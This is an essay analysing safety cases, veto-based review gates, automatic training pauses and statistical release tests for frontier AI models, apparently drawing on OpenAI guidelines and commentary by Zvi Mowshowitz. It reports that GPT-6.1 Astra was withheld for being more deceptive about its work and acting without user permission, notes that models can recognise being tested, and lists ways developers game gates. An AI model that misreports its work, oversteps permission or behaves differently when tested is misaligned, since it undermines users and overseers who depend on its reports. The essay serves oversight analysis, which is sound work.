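On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

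In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes how the approval would work. After the training team has written its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

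This is a combined gate in which every reviewer, rather than every test, must approve. It makes a careless approval less likely, but the reviewers aren't independent as three separate datasets would be. If they all read the same safety case and it rests on faulty records, three approvals may be little stronger evidence than one. The dissenting report helps most if its writer can go back to the transcripts. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to verify the safety case, according to 卜.

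Under the guidelines, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The Indian Express adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block progress, but gives no values for them. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

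OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for that decision: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review the company's conclusions, and a board committee may oversee them. The company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. As with combined gates, this works best when the layers don't fail for the same reason.

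One model that didn't pass was GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI cancelled in September. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that, compared with its predecessor, the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and more often went ahead without the user's permission.

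This resembles the Seldonian safety test, which also compares a new system with the one in use. But the quoted explanation gives no rates, sample sizes or intervals, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference was large or could have come from a few records. Because OpenAI held the new model back, an error would have meant a lost product launch while users kept the older model. The same lack of numbers would be more worrying if the decision had been to release.

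#### A number that is missing

CAISI advises evaluators to share their transcripts, or at least to say how they configured the tests and checked the transcripts for cheating. It doesn't ask them to state how many corrupted records it would take to change their conclusions. No such number appears in OpenAI's description of the Critical level or in Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra either.

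For a pass/fail test, an evaluator could report how many grading errors the result can withstand in one sentence: "We found no failures in 1,049 answers, so at 95% confidence the harm rate is below 1%, unless more than five of the recorded passes were failures." A reader who knows how the grading worked can then judge whether it is plausible that six failures were recorded as passes. The certificates that Khosravi and Huo propose for rankings take the same conditional form.

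### Are formal gates worth having?

A formal gate can seem pointless if senior staff make the final decision anyway. Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, writing that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so rules achieve little unless the staff care about their purpose. He cites David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety report on Astra, who resigned and called for attention to culture as well as to rules and laws.

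Much of the evidence on corrupted records supports doubts about statistical release gates. A developer under pressure can recheck only the failures, drop awkward test cases as "broken", or keep submitting candidates until one passes. Each step may comply with the written rule. A gate can even make matters worse if people trust a decision because it passed, when nobody has checked its premises.

A release gate holds back some good systems for lack of data, even when everyone is honest. O'Hare found a similar drawback in letting a learning program change a shared rule only when its records gave strong enough evidence. In one experiment on synthetic data, this requirement lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points compared with accepting changes without it.

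However, judgement is also open to pressure, and it leaves less of a record for others to check. A threshold set in advance makes it harder to decide after the test that the result was good enough. An automatic pause takes effect at any hour, even if everyone involved wants to continue. Calculation can also show that evidence is weaker than it sounds. For example, a system with a 1% harm rate has a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers in 100 attempts, a result that might otherwise reassure a committee.

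Mowshowitz argues for paying attention to rules, laws and culture together. He would also like more people, including board members and technical staff, to have a veto over training and release.

There is a stronger argument for using a formal gate as one of those vetoes. If a failed gate means a hold, and a passed gate still leaves reviewers free to refuse, the gate can prevent some bad releases that judgement alone would have allowed. It can't cause new ones unless it makes reviewers less careful. That risk is real, and it is a good reason to show reviewers the corruption tolerance next to the verdict. But if senior staff can overrule a failed gate without giving a written reason, Mowshowitz's objection is correct and the gate has little effect.
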